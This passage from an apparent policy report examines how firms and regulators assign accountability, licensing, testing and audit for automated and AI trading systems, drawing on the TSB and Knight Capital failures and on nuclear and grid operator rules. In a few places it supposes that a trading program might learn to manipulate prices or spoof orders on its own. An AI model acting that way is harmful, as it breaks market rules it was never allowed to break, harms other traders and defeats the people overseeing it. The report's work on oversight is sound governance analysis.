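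Exchanges can see more of the market than any one firm. Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to limit how many orders each member sends per second, and to be able to suspend a member and, in certain circumstances, cancel its orders. These powers work against one misbehaving member, but not when 30 members sell at once and each is following the rules. A circuit breaker does respond to their combined selling, but only after the price has fallen.

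## Naming a person who answers for the system

Somebody at a firm has to choose its trading limits, approve exceptions to them and decide when a new program is ready to use. If several committees share these decisions, a regulator can fine the firm after a failure, but may struggle to find an individual who was responsible. Britain, the United States and Hong Kong therefore make firms name accountable people in advance.

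### How the British regime works

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016, in response to the financial crisis of 2007–08, and later extended it to most other financial firms. Regulators approve people in the most senior roles, firms certify each year that certain other staff are fit for their jobs, and conduct rules set basic standards for almost everyone at the firm, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). Mondaq's *The King's Speech* reports that other countries have borrowed parts of the regime but none has copied all of it.

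Suppose a bank wants a learning program to set its bond prices. The regime has no separate senior role for AI, so whoever runs that part of the business, here the executive in charge of trading, is responsible for the program.

That executive first needs the regulator's approval. The bank checks the candidate's record and competence, then applies to the regulator, which can refuse. The law gives regulators three months to decide. In the latest quarterly figures, the FCA met that deadline for 99.7% of applications and the PRA for all of them, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026). These figures don't measure how closely anyone examines a candidate's grasp of technology.

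The bank also submits a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the executive will answer for, and keeps a map of how its senior managers' responsibilities fit together. Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to notify the FCA of changes to either document, according to National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026). A bank could therefore start using a new AI agent and transfer responsibility for it from one manager to another before the FCA's records show who is in charge.

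If the pricing program breaks a rule, the executive is not automatically liable. Under a statutory "duty of responsibility", the regulator has to prove that:

- the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
- the executive was responsible for managing the activity concerned;
- the executive did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

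Regulators can also use Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the rules. The FCA's policy is to judge those steps by what the manager knew or should have known at the time. For the pricing program, reasonable steps would probably include reading the test results, having someone independent check them, deciding who may switch the program off and following up on warnings.

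A regulator can fine a senior manager, publicly censure them, suspend their approval or ban them from the industry. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can also be convicted of a criminal offence and imprisoned for up to seven years, but only if they knew of the risk and their conduct fell far below the standard expected.

### The TSB migration

The closest precedent for blaming someone for a system that few people understood comes from retail banking. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. According to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023), this was the first action against a senior manager for breaking the Senior Manager Conduct Rules.

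TSB had split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds's computers. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015, partly because moving TSB to a version of Sabadell's own platform would save money. Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, were to design, build, test and run the new platform. Abarca had been chief executive of the Spanish subsidiary before joining TSB, where he became responsible for supervising SABIS. According to the PRA's final notice, SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors with which TSB had no direct contracts.

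TSB planned to move nearly everything over one weekend in November 2017. The work fell behind, and Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move. The new plan also fell behind. In January 2018 TSB's risk staff warned that an April date would depart from three of the 15 principles meant to reduce risk. The bank had already moved some services, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with each group it moved. Abarca was one of the executives behind an October 2017 report that found tests had missed some of the defects and recovery had been too slow.

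On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying that it felt comfortable about its readiness, although a few tests were unfinished. It had written confirmations from three of its four critical subcontractors and expected the last one soon. Most of these confirmations came with caveats about unfinished work. SABIS finished the tests on 17 April, but Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. In a statement dated the same day, he used a single paragraph to assure the board that SABIS was prepared, and wrote, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received a 972-page memorandum recommending the move, but not the letter.

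TSB moved its customers off the Lloyds platform on the weekend of 20–22 April. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches, and going back was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress and a joint fine of £48.65 million to the PRA and the FCA, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

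According to the Bank of England's news release, Abarca failed to ensure that TSB kept reassessing SABIS's abilities or that it obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready. He also did not think hard enough about whether to investigate further before reassuring the board. The PRA did not blame him for failing to spot the technical problems, which came mainly from configuration, capacity and coding.

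A manager can avoid all of these failings without reading any code, so the same standard could work for an AI model that nobody can fully explain. Many firms rely on suppliers' assurances about the AI systems they buy. Under this standard, a manager who passed those assurances on to the board unchecked would be in much the same position as Abarca.

The PRA fined Abarca five years after the failure. It based the fine on his income of about £777,000 in the tax year before the failure, taking 15% of that, or £116,600, and reducing it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled. It made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness. Because of the settlement, no tribunal has tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

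### How often regulators punish individuals

Few similar cases have followed the TSB case. By May 2026 regulators had brought no cases under the duty of responsibility, according to Mondaq, which also reported no noticeable rise in enforcement against individuals, at least in the public's perception. In April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other staff covered by the regime. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reported these figures and predicted more fines within one to two years. But an investigation can end without a penalty, and it may have nothing to do with technology. In the best-known earlier case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

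The lack of cases might mean that senior managers have mostly taken reasonable steps, or that regulators find it too hard to prove that they haven't. Mondaq reports that people in the industry generally think the regime defines well who is responsible for what, which is useful even without penalties. But a manager deciding how much checking an AI system needs has almost no decided cases to go by.

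### The United States and Hong Kong

The SEC's market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the broker's risk controls comply with the rule and that the broker has carried out the required review. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate with the wrong wording, possibly because FINRA requires a separate annual certificate about a firm's processes. Either way, a signature is weak evidence that the signer checked anything, and in Knight's case the SEC penalised only the company.

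FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a brokerage firm to put a qualified supervisor in charge of each type of business and assign every registered employee to a supervisor. Under US securities law, the SEC can sanction a supervisor who failed reasonably to supervise another person who broke the law. The supervisor has a defence if the firm had sound procedures, the supervisor followed them, and nothing suggested that others were ignoring them. This approach fits a trader who manipulates prices, but it fits less well when a program learns to manipulate prices by itself, because there may be no other person who broke the law.

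Hong Kong comes closest to requiring a named person to answer for an automated trading system. A licensed firm needs at least two responsible officers, approved by the Securities and Futures Commission, for each regulated activity, and one must be available at all times to supervise the business. The commission's code of conduct also requires at least one responsible officer or executive officer to take charge of managing and supervising the firm's electronic trading system as a whole. If the firm commits misconduct because of an officer's neglect, the law treats it as the officer's misconduct too. The maximum fine is HK$10 million or three times the profit made or loss avoided, whichever is higher.

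| Regime | Who is named | What connects that person to the system | When that person is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | The senior manager for each area | A statement of responsibilities | If they did not take reasonable steps |
| SEC market access rule | The chief executive | An annual certificate about the controls | If they caused or aided the firm's breach, or failed in supervision |
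| FINRA Rule 3110 | A supervisor for each type of business and each registered employee | The firm's written assignment | If they did not supervise reasonably |
| Hong Kong's rules | Responsible officers for each activity, and an officer for the electronic trading system | Approval by the regulator, and the code of conduct | If they consented to the firm's misconduct or it resulted from their neglect |

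### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to all these rules is that the person they name may have had little control over what went wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, though, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A control room light indicated that a valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought this meant the valve was shut, but it was stuck open, and they received much of the blame.

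In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The backup driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, but people predictably lose attention when their job is to watch a machine that rarely fails, and US accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter this.

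The same could happen on a trading desk. If a trader has to approve 600 orders from an AI agent in an eight-hour day, they have 48 seconds for each one, with no breaks or other work. When one order goes badly wrong, the firm's records will show that the trader approved it, but not that 600 orders were too many for anyone to examine properly.

The best reply is that liability should follow authority. If people are liable only for failing to take steps they could reasonably have taken, a trader is not liable for lacking time that only the head of the desk could provide, but the head of the desk may have to explain why the job was set up that way. By the PRA's account, liability did follow authority in the TSB case. Abarca had enough authority to help postpone the move once, had months to act, and had seen reports of the earlier problems. But the board made the final decision, the timetable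 began with Sabadell's takeover plans, and another senior manager shared responsibility for outsourcing. Because Abarca settled, nobody argued in public over how the blame should be divided.

The reply works less well for less senior staff. Britain's conduct rules apply to almost all staff, so a regulator can also pursue the trader who clicked "approve", and an employer can dismiss that trader without a regulator's involvement. A firm might also give the title of accountable person to someone who cannot stop the system without asking permission. A regulator can check for this in advance by asking when that person last halted or delayed a system and what happened next.

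Naming a senior manager as responsible also leaves a gap in accountability. If the manager takes every reasonable step and a program still causes harm, no individual is liable. That is fair to the manager, and victims can still seek compensation from the firm. The gap is more troubling when ten firms' programs sell at the same moment, because every manager may have acted reasonably and every firm may have followed the rules.

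### How large a penalty should be

Larger penalties might make people check more carefully, but they also give people a stronger reason to hide mistakes. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) formally models penalties and human oversight, but it covers penalty clauses in contracts, not fines on managers. In the model, the main danger is a cap on penalties that is too low.

Suppose a client buys £1 million of work from a provider that uses AI and promises that human experts can step in when the AI fails. The client can't tell whether those experts still have the skill just by seeing good work. The provider can make the promise credible by agreeing to pay a penalty if the work fails, but the client collects only if it can prove the failure. If the chance of proof is 85%, the penalty must be at least £1 million ÷ 0.85, or about £1.18 million, to cover the loss on average. If the client checks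 the work with an AI built on the same model as the provider's, the checker may miss the same errors. If this lowers the chance of proof to 60%, the penalty must be at least £1.67 million.

The provider also has to be able to pay, and a court has to be willing to enforce the clause. English courts enforce a penalty larger than the loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court would accept the upkeep of human expertise as such an interest, but only where a penalty clause of that kind could really separate providers that maintain it from those that don't. That depends in turn on how large a penalty people expect courts to enforce. With Bauer's figures for England, where the maximum is four times the loss, the expectation changes like this:

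new expected multiple = 1 + 3 × share of cases in which the current multiple is high enough

If people expect courts to enforce penalties of twice the loss, that is enough in about 46% of cases, so the expected multiple rises to 2.38 and keeps rising until it reaches 4. If the expected multiple starts at 1.5, it falls to 1. The dividing line between rising and falling is 1.77. At a multiple of 1, no provider can use a penalty clause to show that its human oversight is real, so clients won't pay extra for it and providers let it lapse.

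A shock can push the market across that threshold. If insurers withdraw and providers can afford only 1.5 times the loss, the expectation drops below 1.77 in the third period and does not recover when insurance returns. It does recover if the insurers return after one period.

The core of the mathematics is machine-checked, so the doubts are about the assumptions. In the model, a court enforces either the maximum or bare compensation. Bauer chose the figures from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised human expertise as an interest of this kind. The parties could also avoid the problem by rewriting the contract, which limits the damage to the cost of drafting. Bauer discloses running a compliance advisory firm.

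The model therefore gives no maximum for a fine on a manager, but its point about proof still applies. If a regulator can prove only one failure in five, a fine has to be five times as large to have the same expected cost as when every failure is proved, and few managers could pay that. Better records, which raise the chance of proof, would probably deter failures more than bigger fines would, and would give managers less reason to conceal a problem.

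### What British regulators have settled

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) criticised regulators for doing too little about AI. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including a clearer explanation of who in a firm should answer for harm caused through AI and how much assurance senior managers need.

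The FCA replied that its approach had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because of the nature of the technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. It agreed to share examples of good and poor practice. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England rejected the charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach, but did not discuss senior managers. It said it was working on simulations of AI agents that trade alike, the kind of harm for which no single manager is responsible.

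The FCA's examples, published in October, include 20 short case studies and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas and seek expert help when needed, according to National Law Review. The FCA also found that many firms still invest too little in governance, The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports. The examples confirm that senior managers answer for AI but leave open how much checking is enough. Firms responding to an earlier consultation considered existing governance structures, including the senior managers regime, sufficient for AI risks, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023).

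Rules on cyber attacks may add more detail. The regulators' draft guidance of November 2026 would influence how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps to protect their firms, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). AI agents can now attack so quickly that a firm may have to take its own services offline to contain them, which can also harm customers. Managers need to know beforehand which harm the regulator would consider it reasonable to risk, the harm from the attack or the harm from the shutdown.

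*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop to approve each decision. They have a good case for fast trading, since nobody can usefully approve thousands of orders a minute. But when a bank cannot recall a large payment, human approval may be the only thing that prevents the loss, and fining a manager five years later does not bring the money back. The Financial Stability Board's own guidance in October kept human approval for high-risk actions. Accountability also works only if managers expect somebody to enforce it, and Britain's enforcement record gives them little reason to expect that.

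Britain is now making the regime lighter. In October 2026 the regulators proposed to abolish certification and to replace prior approval with notification for some senior roles. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) lists the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee among these roles, both of which involve questioning the rest of the firm. The PRA would keep approval for chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs, and expects about 43% fewer applications, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). The regulators aim to publish final rules by 30 June 2027.

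At firms that only the FCA regulates, which include most specialist trading firms, the proposals would also remove the catch-all senior role that Abarca held at TSB. The regulators believe firms have overused it. Those firms would have to give the role's responsibilities to other senior managers, who may have more authority over a trading system than a technology chief but will often know less about how it works.

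## Licensing the people who build and supervise the system

A senior manager who knows little about how a trading system works can still run it well if the people who build and watch it are competent. Licensing requires those people to prove their competence before they start, and lets a regulator remove them if they do the job badly. In financial markets, the closest thing to a licence is an American registration for people who design and program trading algorithms.

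### The American registration for algorithm developers

Traders at American brokers have long had to register with FINRA and pass an exam. People who only designed or programmed the algorithms did not, as the SEC noted when it published FINRA's proposal to include them. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016), staff of FINRA member firms have had to register as "Securities Traders" since 30 January 2017 if they are responsible for either of these:

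- designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, if they have the primary responsibility for it;
- supervising or directing that work from day to day.

They must also pass an exam called the Series 57. The requirement began as an amendment to NASD Rule 1032(f), which FINRA had inherited from its predecessor. It is now part of Rule 1220(b)(4) and applies to the same two groups of people, according to FINRA's *Registration Categories*. It covers algorithms that trade shares, share options and convertible bonds (bonds that the holder can exchange for shares). The sell program in the flash crash traded futures, so its developers would not have needed to register for that work.

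FINRA had seen algorithms flood exchanges with messages, send orders without checking their accuracy, and make wash sales, in which the same party is on both sides of a trade. According to the SEC's approval order (2016), FINRA argued that developers who knew the securities rules would cause fewer of these problems. The only comment letter on the proposal supported it.

If a head trader designs a strategy and a lead developer turns it into code with the help of five junior programmers, the trader and the lead developer are "primarily responsible" and have to register, but the juniors do not. If one person designs the strategy, writes the code and makes all the later changes, only that person has to register. FINRA wants each firm to have at least one registered person who understands both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the result complies with the law.

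FINRA lets the firm assign the lead developer to a registered supervisor on the trading side, outside the usual reporting line. This gives the developer a supervisor who knows the trading rules, but the manager who sets the developer's deadlines may not need to register.

The rule covers any automated system that generates orders, so it already applies to an AI agent that trades. It doesn't cover a program that only suggests trades or a simple router that forwards customers' orders whole.

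The rule fits learning programs less well. FINRA generally treats a change as "significant" if it alters the code in a way that affects how the strategy works. Switching to a different benchmark index counts, but switching to a different data supplier generally doesn't. That distinction is sensible for a fixed-rule program, but retraining a learning program on new data can change its strategy even if nobody touches the code. The 2016 notice doesn't address whether a registered person has to be in charge of retraining.

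### What the exam tests

The Series 57 exam has 50 scored multiple-choice questions and lasts an hour and three quarters. FINRA's *Securities Trader Qualification Examination (Series 57) Content Outline* (2024) allots 41 of the questions to trading and nine to records, trade reporting and settlement. Candidates must know about order types, short sales, spoofing and the cancellation of obviously mistaken trades. One topic covers market access, including the purpose of credit and capital limits and how to identify pre-trade controls. The outline has no topic on how to design, test or shut down an algorithm.

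FINRA's *Series 57* describes the exam as a test for entry-level traders, who must also pass a general exam on the securities industry. According to the training company Knopman's *Series 57 Exam Prep*, the pass mark is 70%, or 35 correct answers, and 40 to 50 hours of study should be enough. The SEC noted that algorithm developers must meet the same standard of knowledge as traditional traders.

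The exam therefore teaches programmers some securities law, as FINRA intended, but it barely tests whether they can build a safe system. Had the rule applied when Knight failed, it would have covered the router, which split clients' orders into smaller ones, and the developer in charge of the new code would have had to register. But FINRA exempts staff who only fit an algorithm into the firm's technology and test the connections. The technician who missed the eighth server would probably not have needed a licence, and could have made the same mistake even after passing the exam.

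### Bought-in software and firms outside FINRA

If a supplier designs and builds an algorithm by itself, nobody has to register for that work. The firm needs a registered person to direct a supplier that builds an algorithm to order, to make any significant changes in-house, and to monitor the algorithm's performance. The monitoring requirement applies even to an off-the-shelf product that the firm never alters, but a person can pass the exam and monitor that product without ever having seen how it works.

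Some firms that trade with their own money used to be exempt from FINRA membership, and so from the registration rule. In 2023 the SEC narrowed that exemption and gave firms until 6 September 2024 to comply. It expected the change to affect about 64 firms, according to Sidley's *US SEC Adopts Amendments to Expand FINRA Oversight of Proprietary Trading Firms* (2023). A firm can still stay outside FINRA if it trades only on exchanges it belongs to, as Free Writings' *SEC Significantly Narrows Exemption from FINRA Membership for Proprietary Trading Firms* (2023) explains, although exchanges have their own registration rules.

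The rule also doesn't cover investment advisers, which include many hedge fund managers. National Law Review's *NASD Rule 1032(f) New FINRA Proposed Rule* suggests that advisers consider having staff take the exam if they work on algorithms and are also registered with a FINRA member. A hedge fund and a broker could run the same kind of algorithm, but only the broker's developer would need a licence.

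### Competence without an exam in Europe

The EU has no equivalent exam. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which also requires price collars and kill functions, instead requires a firm to employ enough staff who understand its trading systems and algorithms, how to monitor and test them, its trading strategies, and its legal obligations (Article 3). The firm decides which skills each job needs, trains staff in them and regularly evaluates those skills. Risk and compliance staff also need enough authority to challenge the traders. Under Article 2, compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and must always be able to contact someone with access to the kill function.

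This list comes closer than the Series 57 to what a supervisor needs to know. But each firm judges its own staff, and a firm that underestimates how hard its system is to supervise will probably also set the required skills too low.

UK firms must certify each year that certain staff are fit for their jobs, including those who approve a trading algorithm for use, approve material changes to it, or have significant responsibility for monitoring it. These staff do not take a common exam, but the firm must record its judgement of each person, which a regulator can check after a failure. The October 2026 proposal to abolish certification would end this annual check and rely more on the senior managers who answer for the system.

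### Reactor operators

The United States is much stricter about who may operate a nuclear reactor. Under Part 55 of the federal energy regulations (eCFR, *Operators' Licenses*), each operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the licence is valid only at the plant for which it was issued.

A trainee has to make at least five significant changes to the reactor's controls, on the reactor or on a simulator of that plant. A physician must also examine the trainee. The trainee then takes a written exam and an operating test. The written exam draws on 14 topics, from the physics of the reactor to emergency procedures, and senior operators, who direct the others, have to know seven more. In the operating test, candidates walk through the plant and then usually deal with normal and abnormal events on a simulator. They have to recognise alarms, interpret instruments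 and take the right action as part of a control room team.

The plant may write the exams, but the NRC has to approve them before anyone takes them. Someone who fails can reapply after two months the first time, six months the second time, and two years each time after that. For FINRA's exams, the waits have been 30 days after each of the first two failures and 180 days after later ones. FINRA (2026) plans to cut these to 15 and 60 days.

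After passing, an operator must still work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming their duties. Operators take a new operating test every year and a new written exam in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. Their training covers failures of the equipment they rely on, such as automatic controls and instruments. The licence expires after six years, or when the operator leaves the plant. The NRC can suspend or revoke it earlier for false statements, wilful violations or conduct that it considers hazardous.

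A 1983 rule also requires a minimum number of licensed operators on shift at all times, according to the NRC. A site with one working reactor must have at least two operators and two senior operators.

In April 2026 the NRC introduced Part 53, a lighter, optional set of rules for new reactors, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Some of these reactors are designed to meet the safety standards in an accident without any human action. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that their operators no longer need individual licences. Instead, eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence to anyone whose job may involve working the controls, although the NRC can still suspend it for an individual.

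The tests remain. The NRC has to approve the plant's training and exams, and an operator who fails a periodic exam must stop work until they have retrained and passed, under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*. The fixed number of operators gives way to a staffing plan, which the NRC also has to approve. According to eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, the plan for these reactors must provide for continuous monitoring, and operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they work. Someone with engineering expertise must be available to help with situations that the procedures don't cover. (A Californian proposal on AI would also rely on licensed engineers.)

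The same rules require displays that show directly whether a safety valve is open or closed. The light at Three Mile Island was misleading because it did not show this directly. Better training might have led the operators to doubt the light, but they would not have needed to if it had shown the valve's actual position.

Part 53 suggests that licensing in finance can be lighter where safety depends less on a person's action. A trading program whose losses stop at a tested hard limit needs a less qualified supervisor than one that relies on somebody using the kill function. The comparison is imperfect because some of a reactor's protection can come from physics, such as a reaction that slows down as the fuel heats up, whereas a trading limit is another piece of software that somebody can set wrongly.

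### Grid operators

Grid control room operators have an intermediate kind of licence. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, requires certified operators in control room positions that affect the grid's reliability in real time. Candidates pass an exam for their specific job, such as balancing supply and demand or running transmission lines.

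The certificate lasts three years. NERC has long let operators renew it with 140 to 200 hours of training, depending on the certificate, including at least 30 hours of simulations. Operators who don't complete the hours lose the right to work in positions that require the certificate, and after a year's suspension they have to take the exam again. NERC does not fix the number of operators on a shift.

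After the 2003 blackout, NERC required at least five days of emergency training and drills a year for control room staff. This was an appropriate response because FirstEnergy's operators had faced a situation in which a lack of alarms didn't mean the grid was running normally. A drill can recreate that situation by switching off the alarms without telling the participants.

| Scheme | Entry test | Simulator work | Renewal | Minimum staffing | How a person loses it |
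|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Securities Trader | 50 questions, mostly on trading rules, plus a general exam | None | Continuing education | No number, but a registered person must monitor each algorithm | FINRA suspends or bars them |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | None; the firm defines the skills | None | The firm evaluates skills regularly | "Sufficient" staff | There is no personal licence to lose |
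| UK certification | None; the firm assesses fitness | None | Every year | No number | The firm declines to certify them |
| US reactor operator (Part 55) | Written exam and operating test for one plant | In training and usually in the operating test | Operating test every year, written exam at least every two years, new licence every six | Fixed by the NRC | The NRC suspends or revokes it, or the operator leaves |
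| Operator of a self-reliant US reactor (Part 53) | Plant's exam, approved by the NRC | Training on a simulator or the reactor | Periodic exam | Plan approved by the NRC | The NRC suspends it; a failed exam stops work |
| NERC grid operator | Exam for the type of job | At least 30 hours every three years | Training hours every three years | Certified staff in key positions, but no number | Suspension, then a new exam |

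### What a licence for supervising AI should test

A licence for people who supervise AI in finance could test their knowledge of the law, their knowledge of the system or their performance in simulated failures. Each kind of test would have helped with different past failures.

Legal knowledge matters most when a program makes money by breaking the rules. A supervisor who doesn't know what spoofing is may see nothing wrong when a program learns to do it. But passing an exam on securities law would not have taught Knight's staff how to stop the router.

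Knowing the system would have helped them more, because they could have understood the emails about Power Peg. A regulator can't write one exam on this for every firm, because firms' systems differ and change often. The law could instead follow the nuclear approach, in which the firm writes the exam and the regulator approves it. For an AI model that nobody can fully explain, the exam would have to cover its behaviour and limits instead of its inner workings.

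Simulated failures test whether a person can use that knowledge under pressure. Someone who had practised disconnecting a faulty router might have stopped Knight Capital's in one minute instead of 45.

Such a test needs a time limit, and it needs separate pass marks for missed faults and needless stops. Suppose candidates watch 20 simulated trading sessions, five of which contain a fault. A candidate who never stops anything scores 75%, which is above the Series 57 pass mark, despite missing every fault. A candidate who stops every session catches all five faults but also halts 15 healthy programs, which in a real market could leave other traders with nobody to trade with.

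Even a good simulator can't test whether someone will stay alert through months of quiet work, because candidates know a fault is coming, while supervisors at work rarely see one. Airport security services deal with this problem by occasionally adding fake weapons to the X-ray images that screeners check. A trading firm could similarly show a supervisor an artificial fault on a copy of the live display, without affecting real orders. This would also give a regulator a record of how often supervisors notice faults during ordinary work.

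The people who build a system and the people who supervise it probably need different licences. A developer needs to know the law and how to test and install new code. A supervisor needs to know less about programming, but must know the specific system and have practised stopping it. Both take the same exam, the Series 57, which wasn't designed for either job.

### Does licensing improve the work?

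No published study appears to have measured whether the Series 57 requirement reduced errors or misconduct in algorithmic trading. A researcher could compare errors at the 64 firms that lost their exemption, before and after the change, with errors at firms that were already members. But the 64 firms had to adopt all of FINRA's other relevant rules at about the same time, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of the exam.

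Research on licensing in other occupations is mostly discouraging. *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, a 2015 White House report, reviewed studies of American licences for jobs such as teaching and dentistry. Stricter licensing came with better quality in only two of 12 studies, but with higher prices in nine of 11. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compared occupations that some states license and others don't. It estimated that licensing reduced an occupation's total benefit to workers and customers by about 12%, even after allowing for what customers would pay for better quality.

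These averages come largely from jobs in which a customer can often judge the work and a mistake harms one person. Licensing may do more good where mistakes are deadly and training was poor beforehand. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that early twentieth-century American laws requiring midwives to have a licence reduced deaths among mothers by around 7%. There is no similar comparison of reactors with and without licensed operators, because every American commercial reactor has them.

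The most relevant evidence comes from finance. *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) studied a change in an exam for American investment advisers that reduced the share of questions on rules and ethics. Among advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, those who had passed the version with more questions on rules and ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. This supports FINRA's idea that a written exam can affect behaviour, at least when people don't know or don't respect the rules. The study doesn't show that an exam prevents software faults, but it suggests that the content of an exam matters, which is a good reason to add questions on testing and shutdown to the Series 57.

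Licensing developers would cost a firm little. If 20 developers each study for 50 hours, the firm loses 1,000 hours of work once. Continuous staffing costs more, depending on how long the market is open. The main American share market trades for 32.5 hours a week, so one licensed supervisor working 35 hours could cover it, apart from holidays and illness. A cryptocurrency market never closes, so keeping one supervisor on duty for all 168 hours of the week would take nearly five people, or nearly ten if the law required two on duty.

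A costly licence would also encourage firms to buy algorithms from suppliers, whose developers need no registration. The law should prevent this by applying the strictest test to the people who monitor the system in use, because a firm needs them no matter who wrote the code.

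## Testing, records and independent audit

Somebody has to check the program itself, because a licence shows only that its developer or supervisor was competent when they took the exam. The program may not work, or may stop working after a year of changes.

### Six checks on one program

Suppose a bank builds a program that forecasts share prices and trades on the forecasts. The developers test it, and then people who didn't build it validate it, which means checking that it works as intended and within known limits. Once a year the bank reviews all its trading programs together. Internal auditors check whether their colleagues did the earlier checks properly. An outside auditor may repeat some of the work, and the regulator may inspect the bank.

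| Check | Who does it | What they see | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Developers and testers | The code, and how it behaves on past or simulated data | The manager who authorises the launch |
| Independent validation | Specialists who did not build the program | The design, the data, the test results and, later, live results | The program's owners and risk managers |
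| Annual self-assessment | In the EU, the firm's risk management function | All trading programs, the controls and the firm's compliance with each rule | Senior management |
| Internal audit | Employees independent of the work they review | Records of the earlier checks, and samples of the work behind them | Senior management and the board |
| Outside audit | An expert, usually one the firm hires | Whatever the contract or the law allows | The firm, and sometimes the regulator |
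| Inspection | The regulator's staff | Whatever they have the power and time to request | The regulator, which can demand changes or impose penalties |

If each of six checks caught half of the faults that reached it, only one fault in 64 would get past them all. But this assumes that every checker examines the program independently. If they all rely on the developers' description of it, a fault that the description leaves out can pass every check.

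### Testing before use

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a designated senior manager at a trading firm to authorise each new trading program and each substantial update. The firm must test the program away from live trading and check that it works with the exchange's systems. It must also set limits for the launch, such as how many different shares the program may trade and on how many exchanges.

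Firms also have to stress test their systems. ESMA explains in its February 2026 briefing that a system should cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. This tests whether the system can handle the volume, but not whether its orders make sense. Knight's router, for example, handled the volume while generating millions of unintended trades.

A firm must test again after any material change, which ESMA defines as one that may alter a program's behaviour, risks or compliance. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to consider retesting a learning program after retraining it. FINRA's 2016 notice on developers did not address this. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up. If weekly retraining made a program's average order 1% larger each time, and the firm retested only after a weekly change of at least 10%, it would never retest, even though the average order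 would be 68% larger after a year. If the firm instead compared each version with the last one it had tested, it would retest after ten weeks.

### Validation and the American guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, three American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on checking models. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, divides validation into three parts. Validators judge whether a model's design and data make sense, compare its output with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change.

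How quickly the comparison with real results reveals a problem depends on how often the model makes a forecast. Suppose the bank's program was right about the direction of prices 55% of the time in tests, but only 51% of the time in live use. If its errors are independent of one another, the typical variation due to luck is:

typical variation = √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ number of forecasts)

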